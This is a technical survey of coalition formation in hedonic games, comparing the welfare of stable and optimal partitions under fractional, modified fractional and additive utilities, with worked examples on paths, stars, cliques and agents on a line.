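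For example, suppose four agents form a group and all value each other at 1. Each has utility 3/4, so welfare is 3. A fifth agent is alone. It and one of the four value each other at 1, while it and the other three value each other at 0. If it joins the group, it gains 1/5 and the other four lose 2/5 in total, so welfare falls to 2.8. Under additive utilities, the same move would raise welfare by 2.

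### Negative values

Without the link between individual gains and welfare, symmetric values no longer guarantee a Nash stable partition. In the four-agent counterexample by Bilò and colleagues, agent b has value 10 with a, 10 with c and 1 with d. Agents a and c have a large negative value for each other, say −20, and all other values are 0.

Agent d gets positive utility only from b, so it always follows b. Agents a and c cannot stay together, because each would rather be alone. If b and d are a pair, a gains 10/3 by joining them. But b then has utility 11/3 and can get 5 by moving to c, who is alone. Agent d follows b again, and the same situation arises with a and c swapped.

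Under additive utilities, b would get 11 from being with a and d but only 10 from being with c, so it would stay and the partition {a, b, d}, {c} would be Nash stable. When utilities are averaged, d's presence lowers b's utility even though b likes d. Monaco and colleagues use essentially the same game to show that Nash stable partitions can also fail to exist under the modified fractional formula.

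### The worst stable partition

When no value is negative, the grand coalition is always Nash stable, but its welfare can be very low because the value an agent gets from a few friends is averaged over the whole population.

Suppose 100 agents form a path in which neighbours value each other at 1 and all other values are 0. There are 99 pairs of neighbours, so the grand coalition has welfare 2 × 99/100 = 1.98. Splitting the path into 50 pairs gives each agent utility 1/2, for a welfare of 50. The pairs are Nash stable too, because an agent who joined its other neighbour's pair would get only 1/3. The price of stability is therefore 1, but the optimal welfare is about 25 times that of the grand coalition.

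No Nash stable partition of this path is worse than the grand coalition. In such a partition, each agent has a neighbour in its own coalition, since otherwise it would have utility 0 and gain by joining a neighbour's coalition. A coalition of k agents therefore contains at least k/2 pairs of neighbours and has welfare at least 1, so a partition into two or more coalitions has welfare at least 2.

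For a path with an even number n of agents, the ratio is n²/(4(n − 1)), or roughly n/4. So the price of anarchy grows linearly with the number of agents, even when all positive values are equal and no agent has more than two neighbours.

Bilò and colleagues also prove that the price of anarchy is at most n − 1 when values are non-negative. Let w be the highest value that an agent assigns to anyone. In a Nash stable partition, the agent has utility at least w/n, because it either shares a coalition with the agent it values most or could join that coalition, which would then have at most n members. In any partition, its utility is at most w(n − 1)/n. Adding these bounds over all agents gives the result.

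### Unequal values

A designer who can propose the best Nash stable partition avoids the loss on the path, but cannot avoid a loss in games where some values are much larger than others. Suppose ten agents form a star. The central agent and its favourite value each other at 100, the central agent and each of the other eight value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. The best partition pairs the central agent with its favourite and leaves each of the others alone, for a welfare of 100.

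This partition is not Nash stable, because each of the eight has utility 0 alone and would gain by joining the pair. Any Nash stable partition must put every outer agent with the central agent, so only the grand coalition is Nash stable. Its welfare is 2 × 108/10 = 21.6. As the highest value rises, the ratio approaches 5, or n/2 in a star with n agents. The price of stability therefore grows linearly in n, and the upper bound of n − 1 on both prices is too high by at most a factor of about two.

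The welfare loss in the star occurs because agents can join a group without its members' consent. The first of the eight to join the pair would gain 1/3, while the central agent and its favourite would each lose more than 16. If members could refuse newcomers, as they can under individual stability, the pair would keep the others out and the optimum would be stable.

### Equal values

If every value is 0 or 1, all friendships are worth the same, so a newcomer cannot dilute a friendship worth far more than its own, and the price of stability is much lower in the cases researchers have solved. Bilò and colleagues bound the price for various shapes of the graph of positive values. *On the price of stability of some simple graph-based hedonic games* (Kaklamanis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2020) improves some of these bounds. The table shows the resulting bounds for fractional utilities.

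| Graph | Price of stability is at least | Price of stability is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any graph | 2.224 | n − 1 |
| No triangles | 1.0025 | 18/7, or about 2.57 |
| Bipartite | 1.0025 | 1.0294 |
| No cycles of length 3 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree | 1 | 1 |

A star is a tree, so the large loss in the previous example depends entirely on unequal values. When all the values in a star are equal, the grand coalition is optimal.

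**Graphs with triangles.** The first lower bound of 2 comes from a clique in which all but two members each have their own neighbour outside the clique, and these outside agents have no other neighbours. A clique of 12 has ten outside agents, making 22 agents in all. In an optimal partition, each outside agent pairs with its neighbour, and the remaining two clique members pair with each other. Everyone has utility 1/2, so welfare is 11.

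But a clique member who leaves its outside neighbour and joins the pair of clique members raises its utility from 1/2 to 2/3. The outside neighbour, left with utility 0, follows. The enlarged coalition still has two more clique members than outside agents, so the next clique member to join is a neighbour of more than half of it and also gains. This continues until the grand coalition forms, with welfare 2 × 76/22, or about 6.9. Bilò and colleagues show that no other partition is Nash stable. The ratio is about 1.6 here and approaches 2 as the clique grows.

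Kaklamanis and colleagues raise the bound to 1 + √6/2, or about 2.224, by adding a hub and many small cliques to this graph. Hub members are neighbours of each other and of everyone else except the outside agents. They want to be with every small clique, so they bring together agents from different cliques who place no value on each other. Again, only the grand coalition is Nash stable. With about 3,560 agents, the ratio is already 2.20.

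For graphs in general, the best published upper bound is n − 1, which also holds for the price of anarchy. Bilò and colleagues prove a bound of 4 for games with a partition that no single agent or pair of agents can profitably leave, but some games have no such partition. Kaklamanis and colleagues call the general upper bound the most important open question in their paper and conjecture that it is a constant. The question still appears to be open, since *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (2025) cites the linear bounds of Bilò and colleagues as the known results on utilitarian welfare.

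The better bounds for graphs without triangles rely on partitions into stars, where a pair counts as a star with one outer agent. A star of k agents has k − 1 edges and welfare 2 − 2/k. Each outer agent has utility 1/k, so it gains by joining another star whose centre it is linked to only if that star is still smaller than its own after the move.

Welfare rises when an outer agent gains by moving to a smaller star. Suppose an outer agent leaves a star of five for a pair whose central agent is its neighbour. Its utility rises from 1/5 to 1/3. The total welfare of the two coalitions rises from 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 to 1.5 + 1.33 = 2.83, because two stars of similar size have higher total welfare than a large and a small one. In a graph without triangles, the partition into stars with the highest welfare is Nash stable. If an agent could gain by moving, then shifting an outer agent to a smaller star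 or pairing two outer agents from different stars would raise welfare.

The price of stability is therefore 1 whenever the best partition into stars is also the best partition overall. On a tree, every optimal partition consists of stars. A connected coalition of k agents in a tree has k − 1 edges, like a star, and welfare 2 − 2/k. If it is not a star, it contains an edge whose removal leaves two parts with p and q agents, both at least 2. Splitting it there changes welfare by

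2(1 − 1/p − 1/q + 1/(p + q)),

which is positive because 1/p + 1/q is at most 1. For example, splitting a path of four agents into two pairs raises welfare from 1.5 to 2. An optimal partition of a tree with at least two agents also leaves nobody alone, since adding a lone agent to a neighbour's coalition would raise welfare.

Kaklamanis and colleagues extend this to all graphs without cycles of length 3 or 4. Such graphs have few edges, so one can always split a coalition into stars without reducing welfare.

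**Bipartite graphs.** Bilò and colleagues motivate bipartite graphs with markets of bakers and millers, in which each agent wants many trading partners and few competitors. In these graphs, cycles of length 4 make larger coalitions worthwhile. For example, if two bakers can each trade with the same three millers, the coalition of all five has 6 edges and a welfare of 12/5 = 2.4. The best division into stars pairs one baker with one miller and the other with two, for a welfare of 1 + 4/3 ≈ 2.33.

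The difference arises only because millers are indivisible. A star with x outer agents has welfare 2x/(x + 1), so if each baker could have 1.5 millers, the two stars would also reach 2.4. Bilò and colleagues show that no coalition in a bipartite graph has higher welfare than stars with such fractional outer agents, and that rounding to whole agents reduces welfare by a factor of at most 6(3 − 2√2), or about 1.0294. The loss is largest at √2 outer agents per star. Since they can turn the rounded stars into a Nash stable partition without losing welfare, the price of stability is at most this factor.

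The price is not exactly 1, however. In a ten-agent example, three bakers and four millers form a market in which each baker can trade with each miller. Elsewhere, a fourth baker has two millers, one of whom could also trade with the three bakers. This miller has utility 1/3 and would get 3/8 in the larger market. Its move has the following effects:

- The miller gains 3/8 − 1/3 = 1/24.
- The baker it leaves loses 1/6, and the miller who stays behind gains 1/6.
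- The three bakers in the larger market gain 9/56 in total, and the four millers there lose 12/56.

Welfare falls by 1/84, from 100/21 to 19/4. The partition before the move is the only optimal one, and the partition after it is the best Nash stable one, so the price of stability in this game is 400/399, or about 1.0025.

For triangle-free graphs, bipartite or not, Bilò and colleagues build a Nash stable partition into stars and show that it has at least 7/18 of the optimal welfare. They pair as many agents as possible, add each remaining agent to a neighbour's pair, and then let outer agents move to smaller stars. The worst-case ratio of optimal welfare to the welfare of the best Nash stable partition is known only to lie between 1.0025 and 18/7.

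### Leaving oneself out of the average

The modified fractional formula leaves the agent out of its own average, so a coalition of k agents has k/(k − 1) times its fractional welfare. This doubles the welfare of a pair but raises that of a coalition of ten by only a ninth, so small coalitions become relatively more valuable.

The change also affects which partitions are stable. With values of 0 and 1, a member of a clique of size k has fractional utility (k − 1)/k, so it always prefers a larger clique. Under the modified formula, it has utility 1 in any clique of two or more, and no coalition can give it more. Bilò and colleagues point out that a partition into such cliques is therefore Nash stable under the modified formula. Under the fractional formula, the same partition is not Nash stable if some agent could join another clique that is at least as large as its own and contains only its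 neighbours.

In the graph with a clique of 12 and ten outside agents, clique members abandon their pairs under the fractional formula, and everyone ends up in the grand coalition. Under the modified formula, everyone in a pair already has the maximum utility of 1, so the optimal partition is Nash stable.

Kaklamanis and colleagues prove that the price of stability is 1 for every game with modified fractional utilities and symmetric 0–1 values. Monaco and colleagues later observed that some optimal partition contains only pairs, triangles and single agents, which simplifies the proof. Only the single agents can want to move, since everyone else has utility 1. Two single agents are never neighbours, because pairing them would raise welfare. A single agent also has no neighbour in a triangle, because the four agents could then form two pairs, which would raise welfare too.

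An agent on its own can therefore gain only by joining a pair. It has only one neighbour there, since with two the three agents would form a triangle with higher welfare. The pair becomes a star, whose welfare is still 2, because the newcomer gains exactly what the other outer agent loses. Further moves can only take outer agents from larger stars to smaller ones. These moves leave welfare unchanged and must eventually end in a Nash stable partition that is still optimal.

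With unequal values, a newcomer may gain much less than the others lose. In the star with values 100 and 1, the optimal pair has a modified welfare of 200. If another outer agent joins, it gains 1/2, but total welfare drops to 101. As in the fractional game, only the grand coalition is Nash stable, and its welfare is 24.

For non-negative values, Monaco and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most n − 1, the same upper bound as in fractional games. Here stars come arbitrarily close to this bound. If the central agent has value 1 with its favourite and almost 0 with everyone else, the best partition has welfare 2 and the grand coalition has little more than 2/(n − 1). The prices of anarchy and stability are therefore both exactly n − 1.

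The table compares the two formulas on three examples. The ratio is the price of anarchy for the path, where the partition used is the worst stable one, and the price of stability for the other two games, where it is the best stable one.

| Game | Fractional: optimum | Stable | Ratio | Modified: optimum | Stable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of 100 agents | 50 | 1.98 | 25.3 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
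| Star of 10, values 100 and 1 | 100 | 21.6 | 4.6 | 200 | 24 | 8.3 |
| Clique of 12 with 10 outside agents | 11 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 22 | 22 | 1 |

Leaving the agent itself out of the average thus removes the welfare loss in the best stable partition when values are 0 or 1, but increases that loss in the weighted star. It also doubles the loss in the worst stable partition of the path.

Kaklamanis and colleagues find a similar contrast in social distance games, where agents also value friends of friends. An agent values another member at 1 divided by the number of steps between them inside the coalition. If agents divide the sum of these values by the coalition's size, the price of stability is at least 2 in general and 1 on trees, but it is 1 on every graph if they divide by the number of other members.

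### Agents on a line

*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (De la Haye, Soheil and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who care about how similar their companions are to themselves, such as runners who want to train with others of about the same speed. Each agent has a fixed position on a line. Its cost can be the average distance to the other members of its coalition, the largest distance, or the share of them who are further away than a given threshold. The average-distance version uses the modified fractional formula with values of zero or less.

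When being alone costs nothing, everyone would prefer to train alone, so De la Haye and colleagues allow at most k coalitions, as when a club has only k coaches. They also consider the case where being alone has infinite cost. Since the model uses costs, the price of anarchy here is the total cost of the worst stable partition divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best stable partition.

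A Nash stable partition always exists for all three cost functions. If being alone is infinitely costly, the grand coalition is stable. If being alone has no cost, an algorithm by Milchtaich and Winter finds a stable partition. It starts by placing the k − 1 agents with the lowest positions in coalitions of their own and everyone else in one large coalition. The lowest agent in a coalition may then move to the next coalition down if this reduces its cost. De la Haye and colleagues prove that these moves end after at most kn steps, and that no agent then wants to move in either direction.

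However, stable partitions can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose there are three coalitions and eight agents, with four at position 0, two at 6 and two at 10. Grouping agents by position gives every agent a cost of 0, but the partition {0, 0}, {0, 0}, {6, 6, 10, 10} is also stable under the average cost. The agents at 6 and 10 have cost 8/3 each and would be worse off with the agents at 0. They cannot start a new coalition because all three are in use, and the agents at 0 have no reason to merge their two pairs because their cost is already 0.

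The total cost is 32/3 and the optimum is 0, so the ratio is infinite. The ratio can be large even when the optimum is positive. If one of the agents at 6 is at 6.01 instead, the optimum is 0.02 and the ratio is more than 500.

The price of anarchy is unbounded for all three cost functions, except when agents minimise average distance, can form only two coalitions and don't mind being alone. In that case, every stable partition has zero cost if the optimum does. If the optimum has positive cost, the ratio is finite but can still grow at least linearly with the number of agents.

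The best stable partition can also cost more than the optimum. Suppose two coalitions are allowed and the agents are at 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 8. Under the average cost, the optimal partition is {1, 1, 1}, {4, 6, 8, 8}, with a total cost of 28/3, or about 9.33. The agent at 4 has cost 10/3 but can reduce it to 3 by joining the agents at 1. The resulting partition is stable and costs 10, and no other stable partition costs less. The price of stability is therefore above 1 for the average cost. De la Haye and colleagues show that this also holds for the maximum cost. For the threshold cost, the price of stability is 1 if k intervals as long as the threshold can cover all the agents' positions, since the optimum then has zero cost, but it can exceed 1 otherwise.

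If agents can only swap places, the price of stability is 1 for all three cost functions. A swap doesn't change the size of any coalition, so the denominators of the averages stay the same. The argument for swaps in additive games therefore still holds under the average and threshold costs, and no swap from an optimal partition can benefit both agents. For the maximum cost, de la Haye and colleagues need a separate proof.

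When group sizes are fixed, the optimal partition may not divide agents in order of position. Suppose nine runners must form groups of four and five, with two runners at position 1, five at 2 and two at 3. The lowest total cost, 5.33, comes from grouping the slowest and fastest runners as {1, 1, 3, 3} and leaving the five equal runners together. Dividing the runners in order of speed costs 5.67. Both partitions are swap stable. Allowing swaps does not rule out very bad stable partitions either. In the example with eight agents at 0, 6 and 10, the agents at 0 already have no cost and would refuse any swap, so the bad partition remains stable.

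## Does letting groups deviate together improve the welfare of stable partitions?

On the earlier path of 100 agents with fractional utilities, the grand coalition is Nash stable, although its welfare is 1.98 and the best partition's is 50. But two neighbours who left together would get 1/2 each instead of at most 1/50, so the grand coalition is not in the core. Allowing group deviations rules out bad partitions like this one, which are stable only because agents cannot coordinate.

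Allowing groups to deviate can also make good partitions unstable, and sometimes leaves no stable partition. The first problem arises with four agents in a line, with values of 1, 1.1 and 1 between neighbours and modified fractional utilities.

- The partition {1, 2}, {3, 4} has the highest welfare, 4, and is Nash stable.
- It is not in the core, because agents 2 and 3 would each get 1.1 as a pair. Every core stable partition puts these two together and gives agents 1 and 4 nothing, so its welfare is 2.2.
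- No partition is strong Nash stable. If 2 and 3 are a pair, agent 1 gains by joining them. Agents 2 and 3 then both gain by leaving together.

### A loss of at most half

Brânzei and Larson introduced the term "stability gap" for the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of a core stable partition. The gap for the worst such partition corresponds to the price of anarchy, and the gap for the best corresponds to the price of stability. In symmetric additive games, a Nash stable partition can have zero welfare even when the optimum is positive, but they prove that the stability gap is at most 2 if the core is non-empty.

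For the proof, let π be core stable and let S be a coalition in an optimal partition. Since S does not block π, some member of S gets at least as much in π as in S. Remove that agent. The remaining members do not block π either, so one of them gets at least as much in π as in the smaller coalition. Remove that agent too, and continue until nobody is left. Each agent's utility in π is then at least the sum of its values for the members who were still present when it was removed. Adding these sums over all agents in S counts the value of each pair once, whereas the welfare of S counts it twice. The total utility of S's members in π is therefore at least half the welfare of S, and the same holds for every other coalition in the optimal partition.

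The four-agent game with optimal welfare of 36 and core welfare of 22 shows that the bound is tight. Changing its values from 10 and 9 to 100 and 99 raises the optimum to 396 and core welfare to 202, a ratio of 1.96. The game has only one core stable partition, so the price of stability is also 2.

The argument also works when agents average non-negative values, because each removal shrinks the denominator for those who remain. *Relaxed Core Stability in Fractional Hedonic Games*, by Fanelli, Monaco and Moscardelli, gives this proof for fractional utilities. Demeulemeester and Peters extend it to every formula in which the size factor never rises as the coalition grows. This lowers the bound for modified fractional games from 4, proved by Monaco and colleagues, to 2.

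The table compares the prices for symmetric values, which are non-negative in the last two rows.

| Utilities | Nash: price of stability | Nash: price of anarchy | Core: both prices | Is the core always non-empty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | 1 | unbounded | 2 | no |
| Fractional | grows linearly with n | grows linearly with n | 2 | no |
| Modified fractional | n − 1 | n − 1 | 2 | yes |

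In additive games, replacing Nash stability with the core improves the worst stable partition but can make the best one worse. With averaged utilities, the guarantees for both the best and worst stable partitions improve, but group deviations are only part of the reason. The core also prevents players from joining a coalition without its members' consent, which protects the optimal pair in the star with values 100 and 1, as individual stability does.

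### Where the bound fails

The proof uses symmetry when it assumes that the two agents in a pair value each other equally. Without symmetry, the welfare of core stable partitions can fall short of the maximum by any amount. In an example adapted from Brânzei and Larson, there are ten agents, and a central agent and its favourite value each other at 1. The other eight each value the central agent at 11, while it values each of them at −2. All other values are 0. The grand coalition has welfare 74. But the central agent would rather be alone than with any of the eight, even if its favourite is there too, so it pairs up with its favourite and every core stable partition has welfare 2. Replacing 11 with larger values increases the loss without limit. Letting groups deviate together cannot help the eight, because every coalition that would benefit them includes the central agent, which would have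 to agree to join.

The proof also assumes that a pair keeps its value when other agents leave. This can fail under a common ranking, because a coalition may produce nothing without one of its members, and welfare in the core can then be a factor of n below the optimum. Brânzei and Larson, in *Social Distance Games*, study a milder case in which agents also value friends of friends, here with the sum of an agent's values divided by the coalition's size.

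Take ten mutual friends, each with eight outside friends who know nobody else, which makes 90 agents. The clique of ten is stable because each member gets 9/10, more than the 8/9 it would get with its outside friends. The 80 outsiders are then alone, and welfare is 9. Ten separate stars would have the following welfare:

- Under fractional utilities, each star has welfare 16/9, so the total is 17.8 and the ratio is 1.98.
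- With social distance, the outsiders in a star also value each other at 1/2, because they are two steps apart. The total is 48.9 and the ratio is 5.4.

When the central agents leave, the outsiders lose their links to each other and to the centre. Brânzei and Larson show that the worst loss in the strict core is of order √n in these games. They also show that a core coalition of two or more agents always has at least a quarter of the highest welfare its members could get, so the loss can be large only if many agents are left alone. One remedy they propose is a "no man left behind" rule, which forbids a new group from leaving any agent on its own.

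Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. In their earlier paper, Brânzei and Larson generated symmetric additive games with four to ten agents, drawing integer values uniformly from −W to W. They tested 1,000 games for each W. The core was never empty in these games, although it is empty in the six-agent game with three optimal partitions. The welfare of the best core stable partition was on average within 1% of the optimum. The average ratio of optimal welfare to that of the worst core stable partition was 1.69 when W was 1 and 1.20 when W was 700. According to Brânzei and Larson, an optimal partition tends to keep positive values inside coalitions and negative ones between them. A blocking coalition has to draw members from different coalitions, and these agents often dislike each other. This need not hold when values follow a social or economic pattern.

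### Modified fractional games

Under the modified fractional formula, a simple procedure from Monaco and colleagues always finds a core stable partition, even if some values are negative. It pairs the two agents with the highest value for each other, removes them, and repeats until every remaining value is negative. Any agents left over stay alone.

An agent's utility is an average, so no coalition can give it more than its highest value for another member. Both members of the first pair therefore have their highest possible utility, and neither would join a blocking coalition. Without these two, the same is true of the second pair, and so on. The agents left alone at the end have only negative values for each other, so they cannot form a blocking coalition. Since the partition is in the core, it has at least half the highest possible welfare. In the four-agent line, the procedure pairs agents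 2 and 3, and replacing 1.1 with values closer and closer to 1 makes the loss approach one half.

Strong Nash stability is harder to satisfy. In the weighted star, every Nash stable partition puts all agents in one coalition, but the central agent and its favourite would both gain by leaving as a pair. So no partition is strong Nash stable, whereas the core contains the optimum.

If all values are 0 or 1, some partition with maximum welfare is strong Nash stable. As in the earlier argument for Nash stability, Monaco and colleagues start from an optimal partition in which only the outer agents of stars can want to move. Each of them wants to be in as small a star as possible. This is a congestion game, in which agents choose among resources and prefer the least crowded one. Such a game has an equilibrium that no group can improve on. The resulting partition is still optimal, so the price of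 stability is 1.

The price of anarchy is 2, even when at most two agents can coordinate. In each pair of the optimal partition, at least one agent must have utility 1 in the stable partition, because otherwise both would gain by pairing up. In each triangle, at least two agents must have utility 1. The stable partition therefore has at least half the optimal welfare. Under Nash stability, the welfare loss on a path grows linearly with the number of agents, so letting two agents move together removes most of the loss.

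Letting larger groups deviate does not improve this guarantee. Consider a clique of ten agents, each with its own outside friend, and a hub who is a friend of all ten outsiders. If the clique forms one coalition and the hub and outsiders form another, welfare is 10 + 2 = 12. Pairing each clique member with its outside friend would give 20. The clique members and the hub already have utility 1 and will not move. An outsider has utility 1/10 and would get no more by entering the clique, alone or with others. The partition is therefore strong Nash stable. With a clique of 100, the ratio of the paired welfare to the stable welfare rises from 20/12 to 200/102.

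### Protection against small groups

In fractional games, the core can be empty even if all values are 0 or 1. Fanelli and colleagues also doubt that the core is realistic in large populations, since a deviation may require many agents to coordinate for a tiny gain. They relax the core in two ways. A partition is q-size core stable if it has no blocking coalition of at most q agents. It is k-improvement core stable if no coalition would raise the utility of every member by more than a factor of k.

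The second relaxation raises the price of anarchy from 2 to at most 2k. In the removal argument, each removed agent could now get up to k times its current utility in the coalition it is removed from, so the bound is k times as large.

The first relaxation limits the loss even when q is 2. Under fractional utilities, two agents with value v for each other would each get v/2 as a pair. If they do not block a partition π, v is at most twice the higher of their utilities in π. In an optimal coalition of m agents, we can assign each pair's value to the member with the higher utility in π. Each agent is assigned at most m − 1 pairs, each worth at most twice its utility. The coalition's welfare counts every pair twice and divides by m, so it is at most 4(m − 1)/m times its members' total utility in π. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 4. On the path of 100 agents, the optimal coalitions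 are pairs, so m is 2 and the factor is 2. A partition that no pair blocks therefore has welfare of at least 25.

A partition that resists pairs always exists when values are symmetric. Demeulemeester and Peters prove this for all three utility formulas by pairing agents in order of value. Suppose two agents would like to form a new pair. Their value for each other must be positive, because nobody has negative utility in the partition. The first of them to be matched joined the highest-value pair still available, so that agent already has a partner it values at least as much and would not gain. The result can fail without symmetry. In the three-agent game where each agent likes a different partner best, every partition has a pair or single agent that blocks it.

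For larger q, Demeulemeester and Peters prove a conjecture of Fanelli and colleagues that every q-size core stable partition is also q/(q − 1)-improvement core stable. With the bound of 2k, this gives a price of anarchy of at most 2q/(q − 1).

| Largest group that can deviate (q) | Price of anarchy | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 40% |
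| 11 | 2.2 | 45% |
| any size | 2 | 50% |

These values are exact, as an example shows. Each member of a clique of q agents has d outside friends, who have no other friends. If the clique forms a coalition and the outsiders stay alone, each clique member has utility (q − 1)/q. That is the most an agent can get in a coalition of up to q agents, so no such coalition blocks. Welfare is q − 1, while splitting the agents into q stars, each a clique member with its outside friends, gives 2qd/(d + 1). The ratio approaches 2q/(q − 1) as d grows. With q = 2 and d = 99, welfare is 1, and the stars give 3.96. A group of three could block this partition, since a clique member and two of its outside friends would all gain.

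Most of the improvement over Nash stability comes from preventing deviations by pairs, which replaces a linear loss with a factor of 4. Allowing larger groups to deviate can at most halve that factor, and a stable partition is no longer guaranteed to exist. Fanelli and colleagues prove that a 3-size core stable partition exists if values are 0 or 1. They also point to a fractional game in which every partition has a blocking coalition of at most 11 agents, and in which some coalition can always raise all its members' utilities by more than a factor of 100/99. They leave open the largest q and the smallest k for which a stable partition always exists.

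A larger blocking coalition does not always have more to gain. Suppose four agents are each paired with an outside partner they value at 2, which gives them utility 1. The four form a ring, in which each values its two neighbors at 2 and the agent opposite at 1. No three of them would block, because two of the three would still get (2 + 1)/3 = 1, but all four together would get (2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5/4 each. Demeulemeester and Peters show that if no group of up to three blocks a partition, a group of four can raise every member's utility by up to 25%, but a group of five by at most 20%.

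The effect of ruling out blocking pairs depends on the utility formula. Under additive utilities, suppose ten agents value each other at 1 and form five pairs. No pair blocks this partition because every possible partner is worth the same, but welfare is 10, while the grand coalition would have 90. Under modified fractional utilities, any partition that no pair blocks is in the core. In any group, the member with the highest current utility values each of the others at no more than that utility, since otherwise the two would block as a pair. Its average value for the others is therefore no higher than its current utility, so it would not gain from deviating and the group does not block.

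In a symmetric fractional game with non-negative values, a partition that maximizes welfare is stable if agents deviate only when each would multiply its utility by more than k, for any k of at least 2. Suppose a group left such a partition and more than doubled every member's utility. The group's total gain would exceed its previous total utility. The agents left behind would lose at most that previous total, because by symmetry they valued the leavers as much as the leavers valued them, and their remaining values would be averaged over smaller coalitions. Welfare would therefore rise, contradicting the assumption that it was already at its maximum. The price of stability is thus 1, compared with 2 for the core.

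### Groups whose members all like one another

Carosi, Monaco and Moscardelli (2019), in *Local Core Stability in Simple Symmetric Fractional Hedonic Games*, limit deviations by who knows whom instead of by group size. In their model, two agents value each other at 1 if they know each other and at 0 otherwise. A partition is in the local core if no coalition whose members all know one another blocks it. The partition's own coalitions may include agents who don't know each other.

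A local core stable partition always exists, and agents reach one whatever partition they start from and whichever cliques deviate. We can show this by listing, from highest to lowest, the utilities of the agents who have deviated at least once. When a clique deviates, all its members gain. Some earlier deviators may lose utility because their companions leave to join the new clique. But each of them was in a clique with the companion who left, so the two had the same utility, and that companion now has more. The list therefore rises in lexicographic order with every deviation. Since only finitely many lists are possible, the deviations must end.

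The price of anarchy is 4, the same as for protection against pairs. It is no higher because two agents who know each other are a clique, and no lower because a graph without triangles has no larger cliques that could deviate. In the example with two friends who each have 99 outside friends, a better partition needs stars, but the outer agents of a star don't know each other, so they cannot deviate together.

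Carosi and colleagues also show that the price of stability is between 2 and 8/3. The lower bound comes from graphs like the one with 90 agents, in which ten mutual friends have eight outside friends each. Every local core stable partition keeps the ten together, with welfare 9 instead of at least 17.8. (The published proof uses deviations by stars, which the definition excludes, but pairs and cliques are enough to prove the result.)

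The proof of the upper bound first splits an optimal partition into single agents, pairs, triangles and paths of three, which preserves at least 2/3 of its welfare. The largest available clique then deviates at each step until no clique can gain. An agent who has deviated in a clique of three or more never moves again, which limits how much welfare the deviations can destroy. At least 9/16 of the welfare left after the split survives, so the final partition has at least 2/3 × 9/16 = 3/8 of the optimal welfare.

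## What do agents reach when coalitions form through successive moves or offers?

Even if a game has a stable partition, agents may take very long to reach it, if they reach it at all. Researchers have modelled the process in two ways. In one, agents move one at a time and consider only their immediate gain. In the other, they make each other binding offers and foresee what will follow.

### Moves in symmetric additive games

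In a symmetric additively separable game, every move that benefits the mover raises social welfare by twice the mover's gain, so the moves must end in a Nash stable partition. But Gairing and Savani proved that finding such a partition is PLS-complete. In a PLS (polynomial local search) problem, every candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbouring solutions, and a computer can quickly find a neighbour with a higher score or confirm that there is none. The task is to find a solution that no neighbour beats. A fast algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

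The difficulty comes from a problem about cutting graphs. Suppose we want to divide the nodes of a weighted graph into two sides so that moving any single node does not increase the total weight of the edges between the sides. We can turn this into a game as follows:

- Each node becomes an agent, and the value between two agents is minus the weight of the edge between them.
- Two extra agents, the anchors, each have a large positive value with every node agent.
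- The anchors have a far larger negative value with each other, so they never stay together.

In a Nash stable partition, every node agent is with exactly one anchor. An agent gains by switching to the other anchor exactly when the switch increases the weight between the two sides. For some graphs and starting divisions, every sequence of such switches is exponentially long, so every sequence of moves in the game is too.

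These long sequences require values with many digits. If all values are whole numbers between −V and V, each move raises the sum of the values inside coalitions by at least 1. That sum can vary by at most V for each pair of agents, so there are at most Vn(n − 1)/2 moves. With 100 agents and values of −1, 0 or 1, the agents stop after at most 4,950 moves. If they stop earlier, welfare in these games is still higher than at the start.

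Letting agents veto departures from their coalition can make the process much shorter. If two agents who like each other share a coalition, each will veto the other's departure, so neither can leave. An agent who moves to a coalition where its utility is positive must like someone there, so it makes at most one such move. Suppose agents always choose their best available move, and prefer being alone if nothing better is available. Then the only other moves are by agents with negative utility who leave to be alone. An agent's utility can become negative again only when a newcomer joins its coalition, and there are at most n such arrivals in total. The agents therefore reach a contractually Nash stable partition in at most n² + n moves.

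### Cycles in fractional games

Bilò and colleagues showed that agents with fractional utilities who always make their best move can cycle forever, even on an unweighted bipartite graph. This can happen on a tree with ten agents, where a hub h is friends with six outer agents and with b and c, while a is friends only with b. Friends value each other at 1, and all other values are 0.

Initially, three of the outer agents form one coalition and everyone else forms the other. The hub has five friends in its coalition of seven, but if it moved, it would have three friends in a coalition of four. The agents then move as follows.

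| Mover | Utility before | Utility after | Welfare after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 5/7 | 3/4 | 1.83 |
| b | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1.60 |
| c | 0 | 1/6 | 1.67 |
| a | 0 | 1/7 | 1.71 |

All four movers are now in the other coalition with three outer agents, just as they were at the start. The same four moves take them back, and the cycle can repeat forever. Welfare starts at 1.71 and rises and falls during the cycle.

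The cycle continues only because the outer agents never get a turn. If the three agents the hub leaves behind follow it at once, and c then follows too, a and b remain as a pair. The resulting partition is Nash stable and has the highest possible welfare, 2.75. Whether the agents reach the optimum or never settle therefore depends on the order in which they move.

*Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) studies how hard it is to predict such outcomes. From a given starting partition, moves *possibly* converge if some sequence reaches a stable partition, and *necessarily* converge if every sequence does. In the ten-agent tree, convergence is possible but not necessary.

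Zech and Bullinger prove that both questions are computationally hard for additive, fractional and modified fractional games whenever some suitable game has no stable partition under the chosen stability notion. Their proofs use such a game as a component of a larger one and work regardless of why it has no stable partition. For Nash stability, one example is the two-agent game in which only one agent wants company. The theorems cover nearly every notion between Nash stability and contractual individual stability, including those that require a given share of the members who care about a move to support it.

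The theorems do not apply if each move must raise total welfare as well as benefit the agent who makes it. Welfare then rises with every move, so a stable partition always exists. A sequence of moves also always ends if each move needs the consent of both the coalition the agent leaves and the one it joins.

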